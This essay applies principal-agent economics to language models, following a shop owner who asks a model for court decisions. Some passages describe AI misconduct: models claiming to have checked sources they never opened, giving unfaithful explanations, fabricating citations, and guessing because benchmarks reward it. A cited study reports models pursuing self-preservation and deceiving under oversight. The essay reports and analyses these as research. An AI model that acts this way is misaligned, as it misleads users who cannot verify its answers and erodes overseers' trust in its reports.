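# The principal-agent problem between users and language models

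## The principal-agent problem and answers that are hard to check

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but wants somewhat different things and knows more about the work than the principal can see. Shareholders rely on managers, patients on doctors, and car owners on mechanics, and none of these principals can be sure of getting what they would have chosen if they had known everything the agent knew. Economists developed the theory mostly for employment, insurance and the running of companies. With some adjustments, it also applies when a person asks a question of a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that answers in ordinary prose. The person is the principal and the model is the agent. This is the economist's sense of "agent", which applies whether or not the model can browse the web or run programs.

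Long before economists had a theory of the problem, Adam Smith doubted that directors would watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) quote him at the start of *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to decide. They argue that if both look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always look after the principal's. Mathematical models of the problem slightly predate their paper. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) lists early contributions from 1969 onwards, including work on risk sharing and insurance.

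The full problem arises only when the principal and agent differ in both aims and knowledge. If the principal could see all of the agent's work, she could refuse to pay for anything she hadn't asked for. An agent who shared her aims would use his better knowledge for her benefit, though he might still be incompetent.

### What the principal cannot see

Economists distinguish an agent's hidden characteristics, which already exist when the parties make their deal, from its hidden actions, which it takes afterwards.

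The quality of a used car is the standard example of a hidden characteristic. Akerlof (1970) pointed out in *The Market for "Lemons"* that an owner learns over time whether his car is good, while a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on offer drops, buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars then keep theirs too. Economists call this adverse selection.

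Akerlof's example shows that this can stop all trade. In it, the quality *x* of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer would value it at 3*x*/2, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of *p*/2, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart values one at 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4, which is less than *p*. Above a price of 2, every owner sells, but a car is worth only 3/2 to a buyer on average, which is again less than the price.

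The damage comes from one side knowing more than the other. If owners knew as little as buyers, both would judge by the average car, and trade would go ahead at a price between 1 and 3/2. Akerlof also noticed that sellers have less incentive to sell good things when buyers judge by the average of a group, because a seller who improves his own goods mostly raises the group's reputation and collects little of the gain himself.

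*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) illustrates hidden action with a man who repairs machines. His effort determines how long a machine will run on average before it breaks down again, but luck matters too, and the owner sees only the breakdown. If a machine fails after a week, the cause may be a careless repair or bad luck. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, a term familiar from insurance, where a policyholder may take less care once he is insured.

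The agent chooses an effort *a*, and the outcome *x*(*a*, *θ*) depends on both that effort and chance, *θ*. The principal can make the agent's pay *s* depend on *x* but not on *a*. She looks for the pay rule *s*(*x*) that leaves her best off, subject to two conditions: the agent must expect to do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and the effort she is counting on must be the effort he would choose under that rule. If she could see *a*, she wouldn't need the second condition, because she could pay a flat fee for the right effort and penalise anything else. Since she can't, she has to tie his pay to the outcome, which exposes a cautious agent to risk and rewards him partly for luck.

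Holmstrom works this through for one version of the repairman. When effort is visible, the best contract pays a fixed fee of 1/4 and the repairman puts in an effort of 1. When effort is hidden, the best pay rule is (*x*/2 + 1/4)², his effort falls to 1/2, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom also shows more generally that any additional information about what the agent did, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it. A foreman who looks in twice a day is therefore still useful, even though he misses most of what goes on. The result does not account for the cost of employing him.

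### Agency costs and the usual remedies

Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guaranteeing good conduct, or promising compensation for bad), and a residual loss. The residual loss is the harm that the agent's decisions still do to the principal after both have spent what is worth spending. For somebody building a house, these might be the surveyor's fee, the builder's insurance and a badly hung door that nobody caught. The residual loss is rarely zero, and it should not be, because past some point another visit from the surveyor costs more than the faults it would prevent. A user who spends time checking a language model's answers is monitoring in this sense, and the harm from the errors she misses is her residual loss.

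The problem has four standard remedies. Monitoring means inspecting the work itself, as the surveyor does. Payment by result ties the agent's pay to the outcome. In signalling, the better-informed side moves first by doing something a worse agent would find too expensive to copy, such as giving a long guarantee. In screening, the less-informed side moves first by setting a test or a choice of terms that makes good and bad agents sort themselves. For example, an insurer offers cheaper cover to people who accept a larger share of any loss.

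Markets have produced their own safeguards. Akerlof mentions guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and licences, which certify some level of skill. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying. He also observes that chain restaurants in the United States of his day appeared mostly on highways between cities, where few customers were local. Travellers do well to trust the chain, but people who know the town have less use for the brand because they can usually find a place they prefer.

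Most of these remedies depend on the principal eventually finding out how the work turned out. Payment by result requires a result that someone can observe. A guarantee is of little use to a buyer who never learns that the goods were bad, and she won't switch to another seller either.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can inspect a search good before paying for it, but can judge an experience good only by using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* that advertising informs buyers directly about search qualities. It would be less effective at conveying experience qualities, since a photograph shows the cut of a coat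 but not the taste of a wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it.

In the usual example, car repair, the customer can tell whether the car runs but not whether it needed a new part or only an adjustment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three problems: the expert may do too little, do too much, or do the small job and charge for the large one. They start from the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. This makes it hard to bill for a replacement that never happened. It also exposes an unnecessary replacement, but only if the customer can look at the old part and see that nothing was wrong with it.

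What counts as a credence good depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. That gap is suggestive, but it does not measure fraud, because doctors may also want or need fewer operations than other people do.

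This literature applies only partly to language models. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the expert makes a correct diagnosis and ask whether he acts on it honestly. They deliberately leave out experts who differ in their ability to diagnose, or who skimp on the diagnosis when nobody can see. With a language model, those omitted problems probably matter more than the honest use of a correct diagnosis, since a model can give a wrong answer without having found the right one.

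An answer can be a search good, an experience good or a credence good, and the same answer can be a different kind for different people. A programmer can read a short program that renames files before running it, which makes it a search good. For someone who doesn't read code, it is an experience good, because she has to run it and check the folder. If the program also opens a security hole, she may never find out. A restaurant recommendation is normally an experience good that a person can judge after one dinner, although someone who has lived in the town for years can judge it from the name. For most patients, a medical opinion is a credence good. They can't tell from their recovery whether it was right, since many would have recovered anyway. A physician can weigh the same opinion against what she already knows.

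### What a language model produces

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It adds one to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train it in two stages. First they run it over an enormous collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. Then they have it produce answers, collect feedback from people or automatic checks, and adjust the numbers again to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. A model isn't paid, so whatever serves as its incentives has to come from training. Many products also run a web search and add the pages they find to the text the model works from.

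A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, gives an example from February 2025, when the AI summary in Google's search results repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Nobody at Google meant to mislead anyone. Shao traces such errors partly to the way models generate language, since a word can be likely without being true, and concludes that they will persist as long as models generate language this way. This mechanism explains why false statements can read as smoothly as true ones. It explains less about how often errors occur, and Shao also reports that models are more accurate on subjects with plenty of good training text and a settled consensus among experts.

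Plausible output is output that looks right to its reader, whether or not it is right. Plausibility differs from hallucination, although the two often occur together. Most plausible answers may well be true, and some hallucinations are implausible to readers with basic knowledge of the subject. Whether an answer is plausible depends on both the answer and the reader, as does whether it is a credence good.

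Neither definition includes intent. Much of the economics of experts is about people who knowingly deceive their customers, like the mechanic who bills for an unneeded part. But even if a model has no intent to deceive, its user can be in the same position as the mechanic's customer, unable to tell whether an answer that looks fine really is.

### The shop owner's question

Suppose water from the floor above ruins part of a small shop's stock, and the landlord refuses to pay. The shop's owner, who has no lawyer, asks a language model for a court decision that supports her claim. The answer includes the names of two parties, a court, a year, and a sentence or two about what the judges held.

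The decision may be real and relevant. It may be real but no help to her, for example because it depended on a lease with different terms or because the tenant lost. Or it may not exist. Shao lists invented citations in legal filings among the harms that hallucination has already caused. All three kinds of decision look the same on the screen. The names of court decisions follow a very regular form, so a model can easily produce one that fits.

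She cannot see how reliable the model is on commercial leases in her country, which is a hidden characteristic. She also cannot see whether the model opened the judgment or only produced a citation in the usual format, which is a hidden action. Some products list the pages they retrieved. By Holmstrom's result, such a list can be worth having as an imperfect clue, even though it does not prove that the answer follows from the pages.

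She can check in advance that the decision exists, if she knows where to look and has the time. It is harder for her to check whether it supports her case. A lawyer who works on leases could read the judgment and see whether it applies. The shop owner could read it twice and still miss that the judge was relying on a clause her own lease does not contain. She might learn this later from the reply of her landlord's lawyer, which would make the answer an experience good, and an expensive one. Or she might never learn it. Landlords can settle for unrelated reasons, and courts can reject claims that rest on sound citations, so the outcome of her dispute is weak evidence about the quality of the answer, just as a breakdown is weak evidence about the quality of a machine's repair.

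The invented decision is the easier of the two bad cases to catch, because a search for its name should find nothing. The real decision that does not help her will show up in that search, so to rule it out she has to read and understand the judgment, which is a good part of the work she was hoping to hand over.

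## User, model and developer: who wants what, and who knows what

If the decision the model cited doesn't help the shop owner, nothing happens to the model. It earns no fee when she wins and loses no clients when she doesn't. Its dispositions, the kinds of answer it tends to give to different kinds of question, come from training by a company with its own aims. The repairman in Holmstrom's example also arrives with habits his customer didn't choose, but she can offer him terms, whereas the shop owner can only type messages to the model.

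### One model, several principals

In what economists call common agency, one agent serves several principals. A broker who advises a customer but earns his commission from an insurer is in a similar position. In the textbook version, each principal offers the agent terms, and the agent weighs the offers against each other. A language model's principals are less equal. The developer goes first, and its training affects every answer the model gives. A company that builds a product on the model can then add standing instructions, such as to discuss only the company's own insurance policies. The user comes last, and her instructions work only as far as the developer and the company allow.

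Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, give an example of this sequence of moves. A user wants the document that scores highest on her utility function *u*, but she doesn't know which documents are feasible. The model has that information. She describes what she wants, which amounts to stating a utility function *u*′, and the model returns the feasible document *x* with the highest value of *u*′(*x*) − *γ*(*x*). Here *γ* is a penalty that the designer fixed in advance to steer the model away from some outputs. If she describes her wishes truthfully, she gets the feasible document with the highest *u* − *γ*, which may not be the one she would have picked. If she knew the penalty exactly, she could cancel it by asking for *u* + *γ*.

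People do something like this when they ask a model to be brutally honest because they expect it to soften bad news. It works if they correctly guess how much the model would soften it. Immorlica and colleagues also show that a user who overstates her wishes can get a worse document when she is unsure which documents are available.

The penalty may protect third parties, such as people whom a dangerous recipe could hurt, rather than the developer's profits. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts people affected by a system among its possible principals, alongside the users, designers and companies on whose behalf it acts. On that view, nobody can say whether a model is aligned (whether it does what people want of it) without specifying which people. The shop owner's landlord, for example, has an interest in whether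 the decision exists, although he never used the model.

Other authors choose a single principal, and the choice affects what they notice. In *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) treat the principal as an organisation that adopts a model, perhaps to answer its customers. Such an organisation can compare several models and test them before committing itself, so the paper discusses selection at length. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) makes the individual user the principal and focuses on the checking she has to do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also starts from the user but covers only systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip. Kolt regards a model that only produces text on request as a tool, but much of the paper's discussion of unequal information also applies to the shop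 owner, who cannot judge the text she requested.

It is harder to tell how far the developer's commercial aims conflict with the user's. Hila points out that AI companies in a competitive market want subscriptions and users want reliable output, so both have an interest in reliability. But reliability attracts customers only if they can recognise it, and they may not be able to with a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Kolt mentions conflicts that would remain even if they could, such as using a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models.

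### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Even a developer who wanted only to please the user would have trouble specifying what that involves for a training procedure. The training discussed here needs a reward function, a rule that scores each piece of behaviour. It plays the same role as the pay rule in Holmstrom's model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function is like an incomplete contract, one that does not specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. In their view, designers cannot avoid unintentionally misspecifying rewards.

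They fall short of an ideal called the complete contingent contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes this as a contract that would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world and would bring the agent's incentives fully into line with the principal's objective. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models, where the developer would need a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) with the right value for every input *x* and output *y*. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences. Most are nonsense, but they still include far more sensible questions than anyone could go through, and each question has many possible answers.

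The paper's other reason, besides size, is that human values are hard to turn into numbers. This would be a problem even with a single question, because somebody would have to decide how much worse it is to give the shop owner an invented decision than to tell her that none was found, and whether the difference changes if she is about to go to court.

Kolt writes that a system may reach the goals people can measure at the expense of those they can't. An agent running an online shop, for example, might make a profit by dubious means. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that an optimiser often sets a quantity left out of its objective to an extreme value. In the shop owner's case, if the reward covers relevance and clear prose but not whether the model opened a judgment, training gives the model no reason to open one.

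The analogy with contracts explains why there will be gaps but not how large they are. People often sign incomplete contracts, and most of these work because courts, customs and professional norms fill in what the parties left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to work out how to build systems that draw on these outside sources as people do. Their paper predates today's chat products. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing probably picks up many customs that no one wrote into its reward, although training on that reward may remove some of them.

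### The duties of a legal agent

Kolt uses the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law, to ask what we might want from an AI system that acts for someone. Agency law is stricter than economics about who counts as an agent. Both parties must agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under that person's control. Under the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some legal scholars disagree, and one proposed compromise would make agency law more applicable as systems become more autonomous. Kolt sets that dispute aside and uses the legal duties as a standard of comparison.

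One of these duties is to interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, which sometimes means asking. If the shop owner told a legal assistant to find a decision in her favour, he would understand that the decision has to exist, and he would probably ask to see the lease. Kolt reports a proposal to train AI systems to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them more likely to ask such questions. But if the assistant keeps asking for clarification, the owner might as well do the search herself.

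Agents also owe a duty of loyalty. They may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use her confidential information for their own ends. This duty partly fills the gaps in an incomplete contract, because the principal doesn't have to prohibit every way an agent might exploit her. Kolt concedes that adapting loyalty to AI systems is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. A developer who could train a model to be loyal in this sense would already have solved most of the problems that made the reward function incomplete.

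The duty of disclosure requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal relevant facts that the agent knows or should know. A court can ask a human assistant what he knew, but Kolt says it is unclear how to determine what an AI system "knows". Kolt also calls it an open scientific question whether such systems accurately communicate whatever they do know.

### Whether a model can defect

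One could object that none of this is a principal-agent problem, because a model has no interests. The repairman shirks because he finds effort unpleasant and would rather have the afternoon off, whereas a model has no preferences. LaCroix accepts that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the objective functions that people give it. Kolt cites two legal scholars, Lemley and Casey, who observe that robots do not necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to. If a model has no interests, it can make mistakes, but it can't put its own interests before the shop owner's.

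Hila replies that we should think of defection here less as an intention than as a disposition of the system, which results from its data, training and settings. If a butcher's scale reads heavy, for example, every customer pays too much, even though the scale has no motives. A customer who wants to know whether she is being overcharged needs to know how the scale behaves.

The reply leaves open whether anyone defected. In the same example, the butcher defected if he set the scale to read heavy, and the customer's complaint is with him, but if the scale drifted by accident, nobody defected and she needs a better scale. Both kinds of case probably occur with language models, and the user generally cannot tell them apart.

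Immorlica and colleagues also avoid assuming that the model has intentions. They argue that training makes a model act as though it were maximising some implicit preferences. In their framework, the user's payoff depends on what she does after the conversation and how things turn out. The model's payoff, *v*(*τ*, *ω*), depends only on the transcript *τ* of the conversation and the state of the world *ω*, so it is settled once the conversation ends. A human consultant may want the client's project to succeed because success looks good on his résumé, but the model's payoff in this framework includes no such benefit.

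Developers typically measure how helpful a model's answers seem at the time, which Immorlica and colleagues distinguish from how helpful they prove in retrospect. They expect that rewarding answers for seeming helpful will often favour those that are convincing or suggest something new, even when the model is allowed to state only facts. Suppose two laptops each have one excellent feature and several mediocre ones, and the model always describes the excellent feature of whichever laptop the buyer asks about. Its answers are true but don't help her choose. Immorlica and colleagues give a numerical example in which a rational user likewise gains nothing from a model that is always accurate. They note that judging satisfaction only after the user has acted could avoid this distortion.

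Some researchers reject the premise that models have no goals. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that systems built on language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them, including self-preservation, and may deceive people to pursue them. If so, economic theory fits these systems better than the objection implies. But the supporting experiments they describe put models in simulated settings with a threat of replacement or another conflict between goals. The findings matter a great deal for systems that run for days with access to a company's files. They are less useful for explaining why a model would get a question about a lease wrong, because that question contains no such threat.

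### What remains if a model has no interests

If the objection is right, the part of the theory about payment is the first to fail. Neither condition on Holmstrom's pay rule applies to a model, and bonuses, fines and the threat of dismissal have no effect on it. Kolt considers giving models something like financial self-interest so that these incentives would work, but warns that this could backfire. A program with its own financial interests would have a conflict of interest with every user it served.

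Unlike Holmstrom's agent, a model isn't risk-averse, which is a small advantage because nobody has to compensate it for bearing risk. The provider, however, has something like the agent's dislike of effort, because it pays for the computing time that a longer search takes.

Kolt's more basic point is that incentives may address the wrong problem. They help when an agent can do the work but would rather not. AI systems often fail because they can't do the task, particularly when it is unlike anything in their training data, and incentives don't give them the missing ability.

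The theory of unequal information still holds, because it does not depend on motives. Another example from Immorlica and colleagues shows this with a model whose interests match the user's as closely as the framework allows. A woman has to write an email in one of two styles, each equally likely to be right. The right style gives her a payoff of 5 and the wrong one a payoff of −10. She can work out which is right by thinking hard, but the effort lowers her payoff by 4. Without help, she thinks hard and gets 5 − 4 = 1, since guessing would lose her 2.5 on average. She then gets access to a model that is rewarded only for being correct and identifies the right style 90% of the time. Asking it reduces her payoff by 1, so following its advice gives her an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5.

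She is better off with the model, even though one in ten of her emails now goes out in the wrong style and none did before. Nobody cheated her, and in Jensen and Meckling's terms the wrong emails are a residual loss that would be more trouble to prevent than to accept. LaCroix goes further and argues that unequal information alone can cause misalignment, even when the objective is exactly right. Many economists would call these emails ordinary mistakes and reserve "agency problem" for conflicts of interest, though the distinction makes little difference to her.

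Most of the usual remedies also have counterparts for language models, as Kaltenpoth and Müller show for companies. A company can screen models with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or by trying to provoke bad answers. Developers signal by publishing model cards, documents that describe a model and its limits. A counterpart to bonding is harder to find, since a bonus tied to customer satisfaction binds a project manager only because he wants the money.

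### What the user cannot see

Rauba and colleagues name several things that stay hidden when one party delegates work to a language model. They mainly have in mind a model that assigns tasks to other models, but a person is in a similar position. Models work from a limited amount of text at a time, and whoever delegated the task may not see all of it. For the shop owner, that text could include the provider's standing instructions and the pages that a search returned. She also can't see the numbers inside the model that training adjusted, though reading them would not help her much, because even specialists find it hard to work out what they compute together. She usually doesn't see the model's intermediate reasoning either.

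She can ask the model to explain its answer, but Rauba and colleagues caution that such explanations typically come after the fact and may not record how the system reached the answer. Kolt cites work on these unfaithful explanations, including a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. An explanation can still be useful, since a lawyer can judge an argument about leases on its merits, but it is much weaker as evidence of what the model did.

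This matters most when an answer reports work, as in "I checked the full judgment." The model produces that sentence the same way it produces every other, and careful legal writing contains many like it. The sentence may still be true. Some products can open documents and log each one, so anyone with access to the log can check the claim against it. Without a log, the user has only the model's statement about something she can't observe, much as Holmstrom's machine owner has only the repairman's. Agency law deals with this problem by requiring agents to keep accounts for the principal.

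A model could produce false reports of this kind without any plan to deceive, just from a disposition to write the way careful people write. Rauba and colleagues, however, cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 that they read as evidence of strategic behaviour, including selective disclosure and deception by models under oversight. Whether the model planned to deceive matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, but a user who relied on a judgment the model never opened is equally badly off either way.

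The user also can't see how sure the model is, or whether the word "sure" applies to it at all. Hila observes that some chatbots write with extreme confidence and others express doubt. If the difference comes partly from how their developers trained them to write, then "I am certain" from one product may mean no more than "probably" from another.

### Whether the model knows more than the user

A model has processed far more text about leases than the shop owner will ever read, which may make it the better-informed party, like the owner of the used car. Hila cautions that an advantage in information is not necessarily an advantage in knowledge, because philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires. Internalists hold that a person who knows something must be able to see her reasons for believing it. Reliabilists require only that the belief come from a process that usually gets things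 right. Hila thinks AI systems are more likely to meet the reliabilist standard.

The useful question for the shop owner is the narrower one of whether anything inside the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If something does, the model is in the position of Akerlof's seller, who knows which cars are lemons, and the task is to get that information out, for instance by training the model to report it. If nothing does, the model has no more information than she does about whether a particular answer is right. Training it to report honestly would not help, and she would need a source outside the model.

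Ignorance causes fewer problems when both sides share it, as in Akerlof's car market. A user who knows that a model is right 80% of the time on questions like hers can decide sensibly whether to rely on it, even if neither she nor the model can identify the wrong answers. But that accuracy rate is itself a hidden characteristic.

Researchers can test whether a model has information about its errors that the user lacks by asking it questions whose answers they already know. They can ask the model how confident it is in each answer, or look for a pattern in its internal numbers that appears more often when it is wrong. Either measure may predict errors when the other doesn't. If the internal numbers predicted errors well and stated confidence did not, the model would contain information that its answers fail to convey to the user, which would be a true asymmetry. If neither predicted errors,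 the model and the user might both lack this information, or the researchers might have looked for the wrong pattern. Good results on history questions would also not guarantee good results on commercial leases. Kolt (2026) still treats the matter as unresolved, and it would be unwise to assume that a model can warn its user about its own mistakes.

### The arithmetic of polish

Without such a warning, a user has to judge the answer itself, and its appearance helps little if wrong answers look nearly as good as right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and that 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones look good to the user. She then sees 760 right answers and 180 wrong ones that look good. A good-looking answer therefore has about an 81% chance (760/940) of being right, compared with 80% for any answer before she reads it.

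Now suppose a weak human writer answers the same questions and also gets 800 right. When he doesn't know something, he contradicts himself, gets the names of courts wrong or trails off, so only 30% of his wrong answers look good. Of the answers that look good, 760 are right and 60 are wrong, so a good-looking answer is now right about 93% of the time (760/820).

Both results follow from one formula. The odds that a good-looking answer is right equal the odds before looking, multiplied by the share of right answers that look good and divided by the share of wrong answers that look good. Here the odds before looking are 4 to 1. A good-looking answer from the model multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, while one from the weak writer multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to look good, the reader would learn nothing from appearance.

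The model in this example makes as many errors as the writer, but a reader who distrusts whatever looks bad will notice 140 of the writer's 200 errors and only 20 of the model's. Someone who has spent years learning to spot bad work by its look may therefore do worse with the model than she expects. These percentages are invented, and the real ones will vary with the subject and the reader. For example, a commercial lawyer may see at a glance that a decision looks wrong for its court and year, so far fewer than 90% of the wrong answers would look good to her.

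### Cheap talk

A polished answer from a person used to be a useful signal of quality, because it took effort and often some knowledge of the subject. A model can produce equally smooth prose whether or not the content is right. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. Hila applies the term to language models and argues that their output mixes real signs of quality, such as a script that runs, with imitations of such signs. The user has to tell them apart, which is harder the less she knows about the subject and about AI.

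Cheap talk can be true and useful. If two friends want to meet, "I'm at the north entrance" takes no effort to say, and the listener has every reason to believe it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when interests differ. In a simple version, an adviser knows the strength *s* of a client's legal claim, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The client wants to put effort *s* into pursuing it. The adviser wants her to put in *s* + 0.1, perhaps because he enjoys litigation. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between her actual effort and the effort that person wants.

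The adviser can't credibly report the exact strength. If the client took his figures at face value, he would call a claim of 0.4 a claim of 0.5. He can credibly tell her whether it is "weak" or "strong", with the line between them at 0.3. Her best guess is then the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". If the claim is exactly 0.3, he would like her to put in 0.4, which is halfway between those guesses, so he doesn't care which word he uses. He prefers "weak" for weaker claims and "strong" for stronger ones, so he has no reason to misuse either word. With a bias of 0.1, he can't credibly distinguish more than these two categories. With a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing he said would tell her anything about the claim's strength.

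Crawford and Sobel's model needs an adviser who cares what the client does, and his words become more informative as his interests move closer to the client's. In the framework of Immorlica and colleagues, the language model has no stake in the user's eventual action, so it has no incentive to persuade her. Its provider may care, if persuaded users are the ones who renew their subscriptions. But even a language model with no bias could leave the shop owner at 81%, because the calculation about polish assumes only that the model writes its wrong answers about as well as its right ones.

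## Scoring rules that reward a guess over "I don't know"

The model in the example about polish answered all 1,000 questions and got 200 wrong. If it had replied "I don't know" to 150 of those 200, a good-looking answer would have been right about 94% of the time instead of 81%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortage of such replies, called abstentions, to both stages of training. In the first stage, learning to predict text produces plausible errors before anyone has rated an answer. In the second, developers compare models on tests that score a guess higher than "I don't know".

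### Errors that come from predicting text

The first stage of training minimises the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the texts in the training collection, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*. The formula does not measure whether a text is true. A model that has processed thousands of sentences about when people were born learns that a date comes next. For someone whose birthday never appears in the collection, a date is still the likely continuation, but the model has no basis for choosing the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

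Kalai and colleagues show that language models would make errors even if every training text were true, though false statements in the text add to those errors. They show this by comparing generating valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that does badly at sorting must also do badly at generating.

They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. Half the items in their sorting test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as calling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. If err_sort is the share of items it sorts wrongly and err is the chance that a text it generates is an error, then

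err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

*δ* is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof covers two sorting mistakes: errors above the threshold and valid texts below it. Each error above the threshold has a weight of only 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice as much. If many valid texts are below the threshold, the training distribution puts a lot of probability there, and so does the model, to within *δ*. The model gives each of these texts a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the probability below the threshold goes to errors.

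A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term in the version of the theorem that covers questions is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model sorted 20% of the items wrongly and *δ* were 0.01, at least 38% of its replies would be errors.

The inequality holds for any model if the training distribution contains no errors, but it is informative only when the last two terms are small. A yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so the middle term is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. (A separate theorem covers multiple choice.) A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. Kalai and colleagues expect the first stage of training to make *δ* small, because if *δ* were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down would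 improve the model's predictions.

A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and abstains on everything else. The bound allows this because both programs have a large *δ*, which makes them very poor predictors of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had only the first stage of training. Later training can make a model less calibrated, and OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions show that reinforcement learning did this to GPT-4.

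### Facts that appear only once

A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that let it tell right spellings from wrong ones, but birthdays follow no such patterns. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues extend a result from Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). After the first stage of training, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

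The number of facts that appear only once in a collection of text indicates how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once, Turing's method gives about a 5% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen before. Similarly, if many birthdays each appear in only one obituary, the collection is probably missing many others. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

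The exact statement has some slack. With *N* training examples, of which a share *sr* are facts that appear once, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

*sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a million examples, the third term is about 0.12, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, less *δ*. For a billion examples, the term is about 0.005.

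The theorem also assumes that every possible answer to a question is equally likely to be right and that answers to other questions provide no information about it. The 2023 result depends on similar assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption about how probabilities are distributed, the earlier bound rules nothing out once there is enough training data.

The names and dates of court decisions are similarly arbitrary, and a minor ruling on a commercial lease may appear once in the training text or not at all. The theory therefore predicts errors in the citations the shop owner receives, but it does not explain every invented citation. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, yet models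 have often made up book and article titles too. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

### Tests that give no credit for silence

The second stage of training could teach a model to abstain when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. The usual benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so a model scores higher on average by citing a court decision that has a 5% chance of existing than by abstaining.

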